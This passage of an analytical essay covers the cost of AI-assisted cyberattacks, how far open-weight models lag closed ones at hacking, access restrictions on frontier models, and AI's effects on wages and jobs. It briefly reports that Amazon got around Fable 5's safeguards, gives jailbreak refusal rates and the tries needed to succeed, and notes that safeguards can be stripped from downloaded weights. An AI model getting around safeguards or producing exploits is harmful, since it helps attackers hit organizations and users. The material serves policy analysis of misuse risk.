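Polls of that size can miss a modest increase. If one adult in ten reported an incident, two polls of 2,000 people could differ by almost two percentage points by chance alone. A rise from 10% to 11.5% therefore couldn't be distinguished from chance, though a doubling could. The polls also asked individuals, while many of the attacks that security agencies worry about hit organizations.

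In September Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders, but Martin noted that attacks had not yet risen in step with the record number of security fixes. Two months later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC's findings are compatible with the polls because they cover a later period and mostly concern organizations. The number of attacks could also still be small if it rose from a low starting point.

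The NCSC's explanation supports the argument about cost. The attackers used automated tools with cheap open-weight models or access bought from illegal resellers, and they exploited only old weaknesses. The tools gave them no new abilities but made it cheap to keep searching until they found a weakness. Since the attackers managed this without the best models, this kind of attack would continue even if Astra's safeguards worked perfectly.

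The NCSC also says that good basic security would prevent nearly everything it has seen, but a small water company may have nobody to do that work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes a six-month program of subsidized AI access, training and support for such organizations. If 100,000 of them took part, each would get $10,000 worth of help. That would buy a great many automated searches for weaknesses, but somebody would still have to make the repairs, and the price of tokens hardly affects the cost of repairs.

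### How soon open-weight models catch up at hacking

Attackers who can't get past the safeguards on a closed model can wait for an equally capable open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. The developer can't monitor the downloaded copies or recall them.

| Source | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
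| AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, rated GLM-5.2 about equal to a Claude model from February but well behind the strongest closed models. Its estimate of the lag falls within the AI Security Institute's range for 2026 models. Epoch AI estimates a longer lag, which could mean that closed models have pulled ahead again or only that its tests are different. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one hacking benchmark, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI's index is probably a better guide than Z.ai's result because it combines several tests and doesn't come from a company selling the model.

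If open-weight models lag by six to seven months, they would match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability in March or April 2027. The AI Security Institute warns against assuming this, because the lags it measured are weak evidence of how soon open models will repeat the biggest recent jumps. In April, Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind one of those jumps, was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend.

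Attacks may become much cheaper once open-weight models catch up with closed ones. The AI Security Institute compared costs on tasks that both an open and a closed model always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for the closed model of similar ability, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50. If an open-weight model could break into Zero Energy with the same savings, each attempt would cost between about $4 and $68 instead of $168. At $4 an attempt, with one success in twenty and $1,000 of other costs, an attacker would break even on a target worth only $1,080.

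Some attacks also have a fixed cost that an attacker can spread over many victims. In a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. That is too much to spend on robbing one person of $200, but spread over 10,000 victims it comes to ten cents each. Software companies can respond by delivering fixes faster, so fewer people are exposed when an attack is ready.

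### Limits that money doesn't remove

Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model and cost the same, but they differ in who can use them and for what. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists the first users of Mythos 5 as the US government, approved biology researchers and partners in Anthropic's program for securing important software. Everybody else got Fable 5, which can block requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that Anthropic kept the model's abilities and put the restrictions around it. Access to Mythos 5 therefore depended on approval, so a hospital researcher who had it could use the model for a few dollars, while a criminal with a million dollars could not simply buy it.

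Governments can also limit access to a model, whatever its price. In June Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users after a US government decision, because it had no way to separate citizens from non-citizens. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards, which allowed the model to search for security weaknesses. Anthropic restored access on June 30 with a new system for detecting attempts to get around the safeguards.

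Filters that sometimes fail raise the cost of misuse without preventing it, because users can try again. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every try had the same independent chance of success, a user would need an average of about 12 tries to get one answer from Astra, and between two and three tries to get one from Sol. Real attackers face worse odds, because OpenAI watches for suspicious behavior and refuses more requests from accounts it considers risky, and an attack needs many answers.

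Z.ai also gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 at first. By mid-October, two months later, Epoch AI listed it as the top open-weight model. Restrictions on closed models can therefore delay misuse by roughly the time open-weight models take to catch up, or longer if developers abroad keep their best models closed.

### How the cost of AI can cap a wage

Cheap AI can also hurt people who never use it, by lowering what employers will pay for their work. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo analyzed an extreme case, an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work and the supply of computing keeps growing. In the long run, a person's wage in his model approaches the value of the computing needed to do the same work, and labor's share of national income approaches zero.

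If AI can do a job as well as a person, an employer won't pay the person more than the AI costs. At the 3% cost ratio from the analysis of METR's runs, an engineer who charges $120 an hour could get at most $3.60 an hour for that work.

The cap depends on how plentiful computing is. Suppose drug designers would pay $60 for the chips needed to replace an hour of the engineer's work. The chips' owner won't rent them out for $3.60, so AI engineering costs $60 an hour and the engineer can charge up to $60. Scarce chips therefore protect wages, although they make AI more expensive. The shortage of 2026 was far too mild to protect wages this way. If chip rent were AI's whole cost, a 28% rise in rent would lift the cap from $3.60 to $4.61. Rent would have to rise almost 17-fold to lift it to $60.

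Further price cuts matter little once the cap on pay is very low. If the engineer could earn $30 an hour in another job, they would leave whether the cap was $3.60 or 72 cents. The cost of AI affects their pay only while it is between $30 and $120 an hour, or 25% to 100% of their old rate. If the true ratio is already near 3%, the wages of people whose work AI can fully do depend on what other work they can do, and hardly at all on next year's token prices.

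### Why pay may not fall that far

AI can't yet do all of most jobs. In the earlier worked example, where AI succeeds half the time and a person checks every attempt, a finished task costs 46% of what a person would charge. An engineer working without AI could then charge at most $55.20 an hour. Engineers who check AI's work could still earn $120 an hour, and each would finish 2.5 times as many tasks. If the employer passed on the whole saving, customers would have to buy 2.5 times as much work to keep the same number of engineers busy. That requires a price elasticity of demand of about 1.2, which some work may well have but other work, such as preparing tax returns, surely doesn't, because a town needs only so many of them.

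The cap on wages also depends on the price the AI company charges, not on its running costs. In Justin Wolfers's example, a company with no serious rivals could charge almost as much as the worker it replaces earned, so wages would stay close to their old level. Competition among AI companies lowers prices, which helps their customers but hurts the people whose work the AI can do, unless the two groups are mostly the same people.

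A lower wage also buys more if AI makes other things cheaper. Suppose the engineer used to spend half of an hour's pay on things AI can now supply at 3% of the old price, and half on rent, food and other things that cost the same as before. Those purchases now cost $61.80 instead of $120, so at $3.60 an hour the engineer has to work about 17 hours to afford what one hour used to buy. If the price of everything had fallen as far as the engineer's wage, one hour would still be enough. How badly workers fare in Restrepo's world therefore depends heavily on the price of things that computing can't produce, such as land.

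Customers may also prefer a person, or the law may require one, as with a judge or a nurse. Restrepo acknowledges that people may keep some work that economic growth doesn't depend on, because the chips would be more valuable used elsewhere. Those jobs wouldn't necessarily pay well, since displaced workers would be competing for them.

### What has happened to jobs

As of June, there was little sign of AI affecting total American employment. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported strong recent job gains, although 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans in the poll it described worried about AI taking a job in their household. It also reported that technology firms had announced many job cuts, but it's hard to know how many of these came from AI doing the work. A company spending tens of billions of dollars on data centers may also cut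 staff to help pay for them, in which case the high cost of AI would be causing job losses.

Early effects are hard to see in national job totals. If call centers employed 2% of a country's workers and cut one job in twenty, the country would lose one job in a thousand, which normal monthly changes would hide.

Call center work looks like one of the easiest jobs for AI to take over, since it consists mostly of short conversations on a limited range of subjects. But how soon AI replaces call center workers probably depends on local wages, because AI costs about the same everywhere. Suppose an hour of calls costs $8 with AI, including staff to handle the calls it can't. An American agent at $25 an hour costs more than that, but a Filipino agent at $6 costs less. A US company could save money by using AI for the simple calls and moving the rest to Manila, and both changes would count as lost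 jobs in the United States. If the cost of the AI service later fell to $4, it would be cheaper than the Filipino agent too.

Any effect on workers abroad would probably also take time to appear. Ramp's customers, who are mostly American, didn't spend much on AI for customer support until after June 2026, and outsourcing contracts often run for several years.
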